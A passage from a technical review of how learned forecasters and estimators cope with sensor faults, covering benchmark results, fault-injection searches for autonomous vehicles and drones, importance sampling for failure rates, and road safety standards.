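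*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) aims for a cautious estimate of robustness when engineers don't know how perturbations are distributed, instead of assuming a convenient distribution. For models with numerical outputs, Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a measure that needs no access to the network's internals. For a given size of perturbation, it indicates an upper bound on the mean squared estimation error that holds with high probability. Mean squared error suits an estimator better than a count of wrong labels, but like any average, it can hide a few dangerous cases.

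## What experiments show about learned models under sensor faults

There are theoretical reasons to expect that a network trained to withstand adversarial perturbations will cope somewhat better with a frozen or noisy sensor, but only experiments can show whether it does and by how much. Windmann and colleagues ran a large set of experiments with SensorFault-Bench, their fault tests for networks that forecast sensor readings.

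### The tests in SensorFault-Bench

The tests use hourly recordings from four sources. In each task, the network reads the previous 96 hours and forecasts what comes next.

| Recording | Input channels | What the network forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Air quality in Beijing | 12 | Fine-particle pollution over the next 6 hours |
| A wind turbine | 65 | Power output over the next 6 hours |
| An electricity transformer | 7 | All 7 channels over the next 96 hours |
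| Road traffic near San Francisco | 862 | All 862 channels over the next 96 hours |

Windmann and colleagues inject eight types of fault, one at a time. Four change the values: a constant offset, a weakened signal, added noise, and a single spike of up to 7.5 standard deviations. Two distort time by stretching or compressing half of the 96-hour window, as if a sensor's clock ran at the wrong rate. The last two, stuck values and missing data, remove information.

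The faults corrupt only the network's input history. The values it has to forecast stay as recorded, because a frozen thermometer does not stop the temperature from changing. Any increase in forecasting error therefore comes from the injected fault.

For each network, the team drew 10,000 windows from the last fifth of the recording. They ran the network on each window with healthy readings, then again under each type of fault at a random severity between 0 and 1. They report the mean squared error with healthy sensors (the clean error), the mean squared error under the type of fault that harms that network most (the fault-time error), and the fault-time error divided by the clean error (the degradation). A degradation of 1.5 means that the fault raises the mean squared error by half.

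"Worst" is a milder standard here than in adversarial testing because the team averages the error over all severities before choosing the worst type of fault. A network that handles mild offsets but fails badly under large ones can therefore still get a moderate score. The 10,000 windows are also not independent, because they come from the last fifth of the air-quality recording, which has fewer than 5,000 hours.

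### Accurate networks that handle faults badly

Windmann and colleagues compared seven forecasters. Seasonal naive repeats the last reading or the last day's readings. DLinear is a linear model, GRU is a recurrent network, ModernTCN is a convolutional network, TSMixer is built from fully connected layers, and PatchTST is a transformer, the type of network used in large language models. Chronos-2 is a foundation model trained on other time series and used here without further training.

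Each cell below gives the clean error, the fault-time error and, in brackets, the degradation. The errors are in squared standard deviations, so a forecaster that always predicted the average would have an error of roughly 1.

| Forecaster | Air quality | Wind turbine | Transformer | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 0.353 → 0.477 (1.35) | 0.389 → 0.514 (1.32) | 0.634 → 0.817 (1.29) | 1.270 → 1.537 (1.21) |
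| DLinear | 0.329 → 0.536 (1.63) | 0.340 → 0.428 (1.26) | 0.438 → 0.548 (1.25) | 0.684 → 0.806 (1.18) |
| GRU | 0.281 → 0.352 (1.25) | 0.346 → 0.368 (1.06) | 0.664 → 0.707 (1.06) | 0.726 → 0.932 (1.28) |
| ModernTCN | 0.301 → 0.452 (1.50) | 0.336 → 0.397 (1.18) | 0.462 → 0.562 (1.22) | 0.575 → 0.728 (1.27) |
| TSMixer | 0.359 → 0.414 (1.15) | 0.353 → 0.443 (1.26) | 0.475 → 0.555 (1.17) | 0.631 → 0.814 (1.29) |
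| PatchTST | 0.338 → 0.465 (1.38) | 0.354 → 0.426 (1.20) | 0.431 → 0.566 (1.31) | 0.453 → 0.759 (1.68) |
| Chronos-2 | 0.349 → 0.429 (1.23) | 0.401 → 0.466 (1.16) | 0.496 → 0.718 (1.45) | 0.602 → 1.150 (1.91) |

On the traffic data, PatchTST has the lowest error when sensors are healthy. Compared with PatchTST, ModernTCN's error is 27 per cent higher with healthy sensors but slightly lower during faults. For the wind turbine, ModernTCN and DLinear are a little more accurate than the GRU with healthy sensors, but the GRU is the most accurate network when sensors fail.

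Degradation alone is also a poor guide. Seasonal naive has the second-lowest degradation on the traffic data, mainly because its forecasts are poor even without faults. Its error during faults is twice PatchTST's.

Chronos-2 degrades the most on both the transformer and the traffic data, and frozen channels do the most damage on both. On the traffic data they raise its error by 91 per cent, while no value fault raises it by more than 12 per cent. Windmann and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but they offer a plausible explanation, which is that a model never trained on these sensors has to judge from context whether a flat line means a dead sensor or a steady process. On the other two recordings Chronos-2 holds up fairly well under faults, but with healthy sensors it does no better than repeating the last reading, or slightly worse.

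Versions of the same network can also differ greatly. The team trained each learnable network with three random seeds. PatchTST's clean error on the air-quality data stayed between 0.330 and 0.338, but its degradation in the three runs was 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35. The team also compared 14 versions from the second round whose validation errors with healthy sensors were within 3 per cent of the best. Ten of these had an average degradation of 1.33, with noise as the worst fault. The other four, wider networks trained at a high learning rate, averaged 2.39, and single spikes harmed them most. The benchmark's own selection rule picked one of these four, and an engineer who checked only the validation error could easily have done the same.

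Some rankings depend on how common severe faults are. When the team drew mild severities more often, lowering the average severity from a half to a third, PatchTST overtook ModernTCN on the traffic data with faulty sensors, and Chronos-2's degradation on the same data fell from 1.91 to 1.38. Neither set of severities comes from field records, so the benchmark does not show which ranking would hold on real roads.

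### Adversarial training against ordinary faults

The team also retrained the five learnable networks with methods meant to make them more robust, and compared each with the same type of network trained normally. In adversarial training, projected gradient descent finds a small, harmful change to each training input, and the network learns to forecast correctly despite it. Randomised training uses random changes instead. The team also trained networks on seven types of simulated sensor fault, which were related to the eight in the test but not the same.

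The next table gives the average increase in squared error under each network's worst type of fault.

| Recording | Normal training | Adversarial training | Randomised training | Training on related faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 38% | 25% | 24% | 34% |
| Wind turbine | 19% | 13% | 16% | 17% |
| Transformer | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Traffic | 34% | 36% | 35% | 31% |

Adversarial training reduced the damage from sensor faults by about a third on the air-quality and wind-turbine data, although none of its training inputs imitated a sensor fault. Wrong values, especially noise, cause most of the damage in these two datasets. On the traffic data, where missing readings cause most of the damage, adversarial training made the networks slightly more sensitive to faults, and training on related faults gave the best result.

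A likely reason is that adversarial training teaches a network not to react strongly to small changes in its readings. In a linear model, this means smaller weights, which also pass on less noise. DLinear, the linear model, gained the most on the air-quality data, where its degradation fell from 1.63 to 1.29. When data is missing, however, every channel goes flat at once, and by the end of a long gap the repeated values may be far from the true ones. Smaller weights cannot restore the recent information that the network has lost.

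The choice of training faults probably contributed as well. The seven related types include short dropouts filled with the last valid reading, which closely resemble the missing data in the test, but they include neither noise nor spikes. Networks trained on them were therefore not trained on the fault that mattered most for air quality. Randomised training had an advantage there, because random changes to the inputs are much like the noise fault. However, it also raised the clean error on the air-quality data by about 8 per cent on average, compared with about 1 per cent for adversarial training, a difference that the earlier percentages do not reflect.

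The evidence on adversarial training is stronger than the evidence that training on related faults helps. With all three random seeds, adversarial training reduced degradation on the air-quality and wind-turbine data and slightly increased it on the traffic data. In the main traffic results, the benefit of training on related faults comes entirely from PatchTST, whose degradation fell by 0.17, while that of the other four networks rose by 0.01 on average. With one of the other seeds, averaging the forecasts of several networks worked better. On the air-quality and wind-turbine data, training on related faults helped with some seeds and did harm with others.

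The harm from adversarial training on the traffic data is also small, and it disappeared when Windmann and colleagues chose among the trained versions by their errors on faulty instead of clean validation data. With two of the three seeds, adversarial training lowered the error during faults, but degradation still rose because the clean error fell by more. An engineer can reasonably expect adversarial training to help against noise and similar disturbances, but has little reason to rely on it when readings freeze or go missing.

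Reversible instance normalisation, which many forecasters use to improve accuracy, was the most harmful of the methods. It rescales each channel by its average and spread over the network's input window. It lowered the clean error on the transformer and traffic data but raised average degradation on all four recordings with every seed, by 0.27 on the traffic data in the main results. A channel that has been frozen for most of the window has an unusually small spread, so the rescaling may distort its remaining healthy readings too.

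Windmann and colleagues left attacks out of the scored faults because an attack depends on the network under test. They wanted faults that come from documented sensor problems and that anyone can apply to a recording without access to the network's internals. Searching for the worst input would also give each network a different test. Because the benchmark doesn't score attacks, it provides evidence on whether training against attacks helps with faults, but not on whether training with faults helps against attacks. The comparison of 229 image networks described earlier suggests that it would not help much, since training on random perturbations did little against strong attacks.

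### From forecasting to estimation

Forecasters and estimators both turn a window of sensor readings into a number. But a forecaster predicts a future value, and in these tests its inputs include past measurements of the quantity it predicts. An angle-of-attack estimator such as Smart-ADAHRS estimates the current angle without any direct measurement of it.

An experiment on the transformer data indicates how much the task matters. Windmann and colleagues retrained the networks to forecast only the oil temperature, while the seven input channels and the faults stayed the same. These are the results for DLinear:

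| Forecast | Clean error | Fault-time error | Increase | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next 96 hours | 0.106 | 0.188 | 0.082 | 1.8 |
| Next 6 hours | 0.018 | 0.112 | 0.094 | 6.2 |

The worst fault adds a similar amount of error in both cases, but it multiplies the shorter forecast's error by more than six because that forecast is so accurate with healthy sensors. An estimator does not have to predict the future, and if it is very accurate with healthy sensors, a fault could multiply its error by even more. The modest degradations in the main results would then be a poor guide to its error under faults.

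The number of outputs also affects which faults do the most harm. For every network, frozen or missing readings were the worst fault when it forecast all seven transformer channels over 96 hours, but wrong values were the worst when it forecast only the oil temperature. Many estimators have only one or two outputs, so they may resemble the air-quality and wind-turbine tasks, where adversarial training helped, but forecasting data alone can't confirm this.

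### The same camera faults, measured twice

SensorFault-Bench is an open-loop test, because a bad forecast has no effect on later readings. *Performance Index Modeling from Fault Injection Analysis for an Autonomous Lane-Keeping System* (Khound, Mohammed and colleagues, 2023) measured how camera faults affected both a network's output and the path of the robot it steered. The robot is a 1:10-scale car that drives between two lane marks in a laboratory. An 18-layer image network turns each camera image into a steering command between −1 and 1.

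The researchers injected five faults, each at three strengths: blur, rain, a cracked lens, speckle noise, and the uncorrected colour fringes that a lens produces around edges. For the open-loop test, they recorded images from a fault-free drive, corrupted them, and calculated how much the steering commands changed. For the closed-loop test, they drove the robot with the fault active and compared its path with the path from a fault-free drive. They scaled both sets of results so that the largest deviation equals 1. The table gives results for some of the 15 combinations of fault and strength.

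| Fault | Change in steering commands | Change in path |
|---|---|---|
| Colour fringes, slight | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Colour fringes, medium | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Speckle noise, slight | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Speckle noise, medium | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Speckle noise, extreme | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Blur, medium | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Cracked lens, medium | 0.19 | 0.42 |

Slight colour fringes changed the steering commands almost as much as any other fault did, but changed the robot's path the least. Across all 15 combinations, the rankings by change in steering and by change in path have a correlation of only about 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Feedback could explain part of the difference. If the robot steers too far left, the next picture shows the lane further to the right, and the network may steer back.

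Chance could also explain much of it, because each path figure comes from a single drive of about six seconds. Khound and colleagues had to reconstruct the path from accelerometer and gyroscope readings, whose errors build up quickly, and they offer the path figures only to illustrate the method. Extreme speckle noise appears to do less harm than medium speckle noise, which is hard to explain except as random variation. Repeating the fault-free drive several times would have shown how much paths can differ without any fault. The steering figures are exactly repeatable, but they measure the distance from the network's normal commands, not from the correct ones.

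### Wrong perception at a junction

Nascimento and colleagues tested the consequences of wrong estimates on a much larger scale. In their simulation, a car has to cross a junction without traffic lights while five vehicles with right of way approach from the left at up to 54 km/h. They introduced errors, which they call hallucinations, into the list of vehicles that reaches the car's controller. They tested 200 combinations of error type, settings, probability and persistence, running each about 50 times.

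With the injector on, the odds of a collision were 3.09 times those in the normal runs. Collisions rose from about 1 per cent of crossings to between 3 and 4 per cent. The effect varied considerably with the type of error:

| Error | Collision odds compared with normal runs |
|---|---|
| A vehicle goes undetected | 5.2 |
| Part of the view is blocked | 4.9 |
| The view is rotated | 2.5 |
| A vehicle appears that is not there | 2.2 |
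| Information arrives late | 1.8 |
| Distances are wrong by a fixed percentage | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

The direction and duration of the error also mattered. Rotating the view 25° to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, while the same rotation to the left had no significant effect. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, but one of 0.29 seconds did not change them significantly. For an estimator that supplies such a controller, a single error tolerance for both directions would be too strict for one or too lenient for the other.

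The results for distance are less convincing. The average closest approach to another vehicle fell from 8.62 to 7.02 metres with the injector on. In half of these runs, the program determined at random, once at the start, whether to inject a lasting error, with a probability between 1 and 50 per cent. Only about 18 per cent of those runs can have contained an error. Even if the distance had shrunk to zero in all of them, the average for this half would have fallen by less than 1.6 metres, yet the reported fall is 1.73 metres. Some other difference between the runs with the injector on and off must have contributed. The collision results make more sense, because the odds of a collision barely changed when errors had a probability of 1 or 5 per cent and were 8.5 times as high at 50 per cent.

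The experiment also contains no trained network. The simulated perception starts from the vehicles' true positions, and the controller follows fixed rules. The results are therefore evidence about which wrong estimates are dangerous at this junction, but not about which sensor faults would produce them.

### Losing a sensor that the filter knows is bad

*Sequential estimation of disturbed aerodynamic flows from sparse measurements* (Mousavi, Jones and Eldredge, 2025) describes a learned estimator much closer to the aircraft examples. The estimator uses 11 pressure sensors on a simulated wing to reconstruct the lift and the swirling air around the wing during a gust. One network compresses the flow into seven numbers, and another predicts how those numbers will change. A Kalman filter then corrects the prediction with the pressure readings. The training and test data came from 305 simulated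 flows, 300 of them with gusts.

For one gust, with the wing at 60° to the flow, the team removed sensor 7 alone (a very informative one near the leading edge), sensor 2 alone (near the trailing edge), and then sensors 2, 7 and 11 together. With all sensors working, the average lift error was 0.03, and removing either single sensor increased it only modestly. Removing sensor 7 degraded the reconstruction of the air flow more, although the large vortices remained recognisable. Removing sensor 2 made almost no difference to the reconstruction. With all three sensors removed, the result was about as good as with only sensor 7 removed, because the filter gave more weight to neighbouring sensors.

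These results do not show that the estimator would survive an undetected fault. Mousavi and colleagues simulated the loss of a sensor by telling the filter that its noise variance was 1,000 times as large as that of the others. In the simplest Kalman filter, with one sensor and one unknown, the weight given to a new reading is:

K = P/(P + R)

A Kalman filter weights a sensor reading by K = P/(P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the sensor's noise. If both are 1, K is 0.5, and a frozen reading that is 2 units too low pulls the estimate down by 1 unit. Raising R to 1,000 reduces K to about 0.001, and the same reading then pulls the estimate down by 0.002 units. If nothing signals that the sensor has frozen, R stays at 1 and the reading keeps its normal weight of 0.5.

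An undetected freeze could be especially harmful in this design. The prediction network cannot predict a gust, so the filter depends on the pressure readings to detect one. A leading-edge sensor that froze just before a gust arrived would keep giving its reading for undisturbed air. The experiment is better evidence of redundancy than of tolerance to undetected faults. If another system identifies the bad sensor, the remaining ones provide enough information for a good estimate of lift, at least in the one gust tested.

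### Faults and attacks on one system

Faults and attacks are easiest to compare when they are applied to the same system at the same strength. *MDRC* (2026) does this for traffic-signal control, using a learned system that reconstructs the traffic state from corrupted sensor data. The disturbances include Gaussian and uniform random noise, missing data from damaged or jammed sensors, and attacks that query the controller repeatedly to find the changes that maximise its errors. A common intensity limit makes it possible to separate the effect of searching for a harmful change from the effect of its size. As with the pressure sensors, the design assumes that a separate monitor detects the problem and triggers the recovery, so it tests how well the system repairs bad data but not whether it would detect them. *MDRC* also classes the random noise as an attack, although a worn sensor could produce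 the same readings.

Training can also combine the two approaches. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) describes simulated self-driving vehicles that learn to merge onto a motorway while a second network learns to inject harmful faults into their observations. The injecting network controls the size of each error, but it cannot choose which vehicle receives it or which neighbouring vehicle's data it affects. The argument for this method is that vehicles trained with random faults mostly practise on minor ones and remain vulnerable to critical ones. If that also holds for forecasting, training on related faults in SensorFault-Bench may have produced weak results partly because those faults were drawn at random.

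## Searching for the faults that do most harm

When an engineer injects faults at random, most runs test faults that do little harm. A gradient-based attack finds harmful inputs quickly, but they are often inputs that no broken sensor would produce. Some tests combine the two approaches by searching for the most harmful faults that equipment could plausibly develop.

### What the search may change

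*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a fault by its type, the condition that activates it, its duration, its severity and the hazard it should lead to. Its faults corrupt a car's mission commands, but the first four properties also define a search space for sensor faults. For an accelerometer, the search could vary the fault type (a freeze or a bias), its size, start time and duration, and the manoeuvre during which it occurs.

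An attack that may change every reading has many more numbers to choose than the fault search, which has about five. If nine sensors each send 50 readings a second, the attacker chooses 27,000 numbers for each minute of data. However, the fault search includes large changes, such as a zero output, that a small perturbation budget rules out.

Even a restricted space of faults is usually too large to test in full. *Avis* (Taylor, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a simple drone with seven sensors, any combination of which can fail. At 1,000 readings a second, that makes (2⁷ − 1) × 1,000 = 127,000 possible injections for each second of flight.

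### Bayesian fault injection in DriveFI

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues presented an early search of this kind, DriveFI, in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). They ran it on Apollo 3.0, Baidu's self-driving software, in three simulated city drives of 2,400 camera frames each. Each of 41 fault types set one software variable to a wrong value, often its maximum or minimum, for a single frame, which gave 98,400 possible faults per drive. Each fault took nine minutes to simulate, so simulating all the faults for one drive would have taken 615 days.

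DriveFI predicts which faults are worth simulating. It calculates a safety margin δ, the distance the car can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it. The search has five steps:

1. The team simulates each drive without a fault and records the software's variables in every frame.
2. They train a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities, on fault-free runs and runs with random faults. Its links follow the flow of data through the driving software, from the perceived surroundings to the throttle, brakes and steering.
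3. For each frame and fault type, DriveFI sets the faulty variable to its wrong value and keeps the recorded values of everything the fault can't affect. The network then predicts the car's speed, direction and steering angle one step later.
4. Equations of motion turn this prediction into a stopping distance and a new δ. If the fault is critical, DriveFI adds it to a list.
5. The team injects the listed faults into the full simulation, one at a time.

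The third step depends on the difference between setting a variable and observing it. In normal driving, full throttle usually means the road is clear. If the network treated a corrupted throttle value as an observation, it might infer a clear road and predict no harm. DriveFI therefore cuts the links to the throttle from its usual causes, so the calculation still accounts for the pedestrian ahead.

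In one example, a car is travelling at 33.5 metres a second when another vehicle changes lane and reduces δ from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6. If the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, an extra 0.5 metres a second of speed lengthens its stopping distance by about 2.8 metres, which makes δ negative. The same fault would have been harmless if δ had still been 20 metres.

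The search listed 561 critical faults in less than four hours. Simulating them took about 54 more hours, and 460 of them, or 82 per cent, brought the car within a metre of an obstacle or more than 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane. All of these hazards came from 68 of the 7,200 frames. Many of those frames were moments when the software had just registered a pedestrian or the car had just started to brake.

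By contrast, 5,000 random experiments over several weeks produced no hazards. The 460 hazards are about one in 640 of the listed possibilities, so 5,000 random draws from the same list should have found about eight. But the two sets of experiments differed. The random set included 2,400 bit flips in the graphics processor of a different driving system, NVIDIA's DriveAV, and few of those flips affected the driving commands. Faults with randomly chosen start times did cause a few hazards when they lasted longer, for example when the throttle stayed at its maximum for 30 frames.

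Jha and colleagues report a speed-up of 3,690 times, based on comparing four hours of prediction with 615 days of simulation. Adding the 54 hours of simulation and counting all three drives reduces the speed-up to about 760 times. That is still large, but nobody knows how many dangerous faults the network wrongly predicted to be harmless.

DriveFI is better evidence about the timing of faults than about sensors, because the variables it corrupted most often come after the raw sensor readings. These were the throttle command, the input to the controller and the type of obstacle reported after the software had combined the sensor data.

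### Searching among sensor faults

FADE applies this kind of search to sensor faults. It is a fuzzer, a program that generates many inputs and uses the results to choose the next ones. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They built it with 16 camera faults and eight lidar faults and tested it on Apollo, a driving system that combines data from both sensors.

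For each fault and traffic scenario, FADE starts with random settings, such as the angle by which a lidar has turned on its mount. It simulates the drive with each setting and keeps the four that score best. A setting scores well if it brings the car closer in time to a collision than in the fault-free drive, or moves it further from its fault-free path. FADE then mixes and slightly alters the best settings, and repeats this until the top four stay the same for three rounds. It counts a collision, a traffic offence, an obstructed road user or a missed destination only if the fault-free drive had none of these.

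Tian and colleagues tested each fault in 100 scenarios and repeated the experiment ten times. On average, a lidar that had rotated on its mount caused 95 safety violations per 100 scenarios, while a rotated camera caused 0.6. A broken camera lens caused 34.2, and mist on the lens caused 0.2. Some faults did harm only in particular situations. A reddish tint made Apollo mistake green traffic lights for red ones and stop, and a yellowish tint made it mistake yellow lights for green ones and drive on.

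Random settings exposed fewer violations than the search did in the same number of simulations. They still revealed every type of lidar fault that could cause a violation, so for lidar the search mainly found more cases of problems that random testing had already exposed.

The team then recreated some of the failures on a real vehicle. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, turned the lidar by hand and shone a bright torch at the sensors, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. The violations recurred in 60 per cent of the lens-covering cases, 82 per cent of the turned-lidar cases and 92 per cent of the strong-light cases. Some may not have recurred because the improvised faults differed from the simulated ones, or because of errors in the simulator.

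Avis takes a simpler approach for drones. It injects sensor failures near changes of flight mode, such as from landing to switched off, because code for handling failures often assumes a particular mode. It also skips equivalent cases. For example, if a drone has one main compass and two spares, losing either spare should have the same effect, so Avis tests only one. Avis found 2.4 times as many unsafe conditions per simulation as Taylor and colleagues' own version of Bayesian fault injection, and it found ten previously unknown bugs in two widely used flight controllers. Developers had confirmed two of the ten when the paper appeared. Avis covers only sensors that stop working and report it, so it would not find problems caused by a sensor that freezes without reporting a fault.

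### Tests written by a language model

Setting up the tests is slow, so *FaultGene* uses a language model to write them. An engineer gives the model a traffic scenario, written as a short program, and the type, timing and severity of a fault. The model returns a program that includes the fault's effects. The test then runs on the same type of computer that the car uses, connected to a simulator.

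During development, a second model compared videos of the generated tests with tests that engineers had built by hand. Any mismatch, crash or fault without a visible effect led to a rewrite. The team trained the language model on 600 corrected programs and tested it on 200 new combinations of scenario and fault. For a driving system with separate perception, planning and control, 89 per cent of the model's programs compiled and ran to the end after training, up from 55 per cent before.

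The generated tests reproduced the main pattern of the hand-built ones. When the share of lost camera frames rose from 1 to 10 per cent, the success rate for overtaking fell from 97 to 55 per cent in the hand-built tests and from 95 to 62 per cent in the generated ones. In both, lost frames affected following another vehicle much less.

The estimated preparation time fell from 12 hours to ten minutes per type of fault. For a campaign with 20 types and 1,000 runs, the total time fell only from 440 to 203 hours, because the runs take 200 hours. These figures exclude the time needed to build the training examples.

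FaultGene's training also favours harmful faults, even though the system doesn't search for the worst one. If a fault had no effect, the feedback could be to make it more severe. The share of generated tests that end badly is therefore a poor estimate of how often such faults would do harm on the road.

### Why a count of failures is not a probability

The same problem affects FADE's count of 95 violations. Suppose that in every scenario, one in ten possible lidar angles is dangerous. A tester who samples 100 random angles per scenario, and counts a scenario if more than five cause a violation, will count about 94 per cent of the scenarios. A search that learns from its results could reach that figure with a smaller share of dangerous angles.

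Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, provide a clear example from a commercial self-driving lorry. In a simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the lorry while noise distorts the position at which the lorry perceives it. The standard deviation of the noise along the road is one metre plus 2 per cent of the distance. They chose the noise in three ways:

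| Method | Runs | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the noise model | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

In adaptive stress testing, a program learns by trial and error which noise to add at each moment. It scores higher when the noise is likely and loses points if the run ends without a collision. Diffusion-based sampling repeatedly trains a generator on the 30 per cent of noise sequences that brought the vehicles closest together.

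The lorry and the noise model were the same in all three rows, so the differences come from how the team chose the noise. The 2,000 random runs produced no collisions, so by the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the collision probability under this noise model is about 0.15 per cent. Neither search result is an estimate of that probability.

*ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023) reports a similar kind of figure for bit flips inside networks. It chooses faults by how strongly each weight or activation influences the output, and finds critical faults up to 15 times as often as random selection does. This figure compares the two selection methods and doesn't measure how likely a bit flip is to do harm.

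### Recovering the true rate

Importance sampling corrects for the way the tester chose the faults. Let p(f) be the probability of fault f in service, given that a fault occurs, and q(f) the probability that the tester draws it. Let z(f) be 1 if the fault causes a failure and 0 otherwise. The probability that a fault causes a failure is:

1 − C = Σ p(f)·z(f) = Σ q(f)·[p(f)/q(f)]·z(f)

The second sum is an average over faults drawn with probabilities q, in which each failure counts p(f)/q(f) times. After N runs, the estimate is therefore:

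(1/N) Σ z(fᵢ)·p(fᵢ)/q(fᵢ)

Suppose an accelerometer freezes during cruise, a gentle turn or a steep turn. The estimator never fails in cruise, fails in 2 per cent of gentle turns and fails in half of steep turns. The tester runs 1,000 simulations, mostly in turns:

| Situation | p | q | Weight p/q | Runs | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 0.949 | 0.1 | 9.49 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
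| Gentle turn | 0.050 | 0.3 | 0.167 | 300 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Steep turn | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.00167 | 600 | 300 | 0.5 |

The raw failure rate is 306 in 1,000, or 30.6 per cent. The weighted rate is 0.15 per cent, which equals the true value of 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0015. Real results would vary around this value with a standard error of about 0.04 percentage points. If faults were drawn at random from p, the standard error would be 0.12 points, so the tester would need about nine times as many runs for the same accuracy.

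The search that finds failures most often may not be the best one for estimating their probability. Steep turns produce nearly all the failures in this campaign, but gentle turns account for two-thirds of the failures in service. The estimate is most accurate when the tester runs about ten times as many gentle turns as steep ones.

If each fault always has the same outcome, the ideal q would contain only the faults that cause failures, each in proportion to p. Calculating that q exactly requires the failure probability, which is what the tester wants to find. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a study of language-model testing, approximates the ideal q with the cross-entropy method, repeatedly drawing cases, seeing which fail, and shifting q towards those failures.

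### When the correction fails

Suppose that one cruise freeze in 1,000 also causes a failure. The true rate rises to about 0.24 per cent. But the 100 cruise runs have a 90 per cent chance of including no failure, which would leave the estimate at around 0.15 per cent. If one run does fail, its weight of 9.49 raises the estimate to about 1.1 per cent. A few runs with large weights can therefore largely determine the estimate.

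If the tester never runs cruise, more simulations won't help. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that such an omission can go unnoticed because the results may look precise. For example, an accelerometer's bias might follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit, and the estimator might fail if the bias is above +4 or below −3. If a search finds only the upper region and draws biases around +4, its weighted estimate will settle near 0.003 per cent, while the true failure rate is 0.138 per cent, about 44 times as high. Hardly any draws will reach −3, so the tester will see no sign that anything is missing.

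A common precaution is to draw some of the faults from p. If these make up half the runs, no weight can exceed two, and in the earlier example a cruise failure would shift the estimate by less than 0.2 percentage points. This limits the error from a missed region, but the tester still has to draw enough faults from p to find that region.

Arief and colleagues propose a stronger safeguard. They train a classifier to draw a boundary around all the failures, even if it also encloses some harmless cases, and estimate the probability of everything inside. This gives an upper limit on the failure probability. The guarantee requires, roughly, that making a harmful disturbance larger never makes it harmless. Sensor faults can violate this condition. For example, the drones tested by Khan and colleagues crashed less often under longer faults.

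Importance sampling also requires a known q. FADE selects faults in rounds without producing a known q, so an engineer can't simply reweight the violations it finds. DriveFI has a finite list of faults, so its users could instead add up the real probabilities of the 460 hazardous ones to get a lower limit on the probability of a hazardous fault in those drives. Both methods need an accurate p, which is hard to estimate for rare faults because there are few records of them.

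### Are the worst faults too unlikely to matter?

A search may return faults so improbable that no operator will see them. In the lorry tests, the log probability density of the noise averaged −2,870 for collisions found by adaptive stress testing and −1,491 for those found by diffusion-based sampling. Runs stopped at collision, so their lengths may differ. For two noise sequences of equal length, however, that gap would make the one from diffusion-based sampling about 10⁶⁰⁰ times as probable.

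The adaptive search earned a higher score for choosing likely noise, but the penalty for missing a collision outweighed that reward. In earlier trials, cutting the fixed part of the penalty from 10,000 to 1,000 made the noise much more probable, but the share of runs with a collision fell from 96 to 72 per cent. Warner and colleagues also found that the program had learned to shift the perceived position right and then left, although only the leftward shift was needed for a collision. An engineer can remove such unnecessary noise and check whether a more likely version still causes a collision.

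Defenders of these searches can answer that finding individual failures is a separate task from estimating their probability. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) calls the first task falsification. Once a search has found a failure, the engineer can work out which conditions produce it and how often those conditions occur.

The Avis study describes a bug that appeared when a drone's motion sensors failed less than two metres above the ground at the end of a landing. The flight controller switched to satellite navigation and tried to fly home, but satellite altitude is too imprecise that close to the ground, and the drone crashed. Suppose a drone spends four seconds of each 20-minute flight in that zone, and its motion sensors fail once in 10,000 hours. The bug would cause a crash about once in three million flight hours. Checking the altitude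 before switching would prevent the crash, but a random fault-injection campaign would probably miss the bug.

A neural estimator has no single line of code to correct, but engineers can add the harmful faults to its training data or check its inputs. Retraining may move the weakness to another manoeuvre, so they have to repeat the search afterwards. Meanwhile, they can estimate how much a weakness matters from how common the fault is. For example, if an estimator fails whenever a lidar has turned by more than 2°, a workshop can measure how many lidars on vehicles in service have turned that far.

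## How safety standards and law separate faults from attacks

Before a manufacturer sells a car or aircraft with a neural estimator, it has to show that the risk from faulty sensor readings is acceptable. The evidence it needs depends partly on what made the readings wrong. Standards and laws generally separate broken equipment from deliberate attacks, and the standards for road vehicles add a third category for equipment that works as designed but not well enough.

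### One fogged camera under four road standards

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard from A to D, with D the most demanding level, and the standard recommends fault-injection tests, most strongly at the upper levels. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction because a sensor or algorithm isn't good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 as a specification rather than a full standard, adapts both approaches to AI components. ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity engineering, covers attacks.

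A camera with a misted lens could fall under any of these:

| What went wrong | Standard | Evidence that engineers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| The lens heater broke | ISO 26262 | Fault-injection tests in which the car detects the failure and reaches a safe state in time |
| The heater works, but the car has just left a cold garage on a humid day | ISO 21448 | Tests in weather that causes misting, and limits on when the car may drive itself |
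| A person could still see the pedestrian through the mist, but the network trained almost entirely on clear images | ISO/PAS 8800 | Misted images in the training and test data, and the network's results on them |
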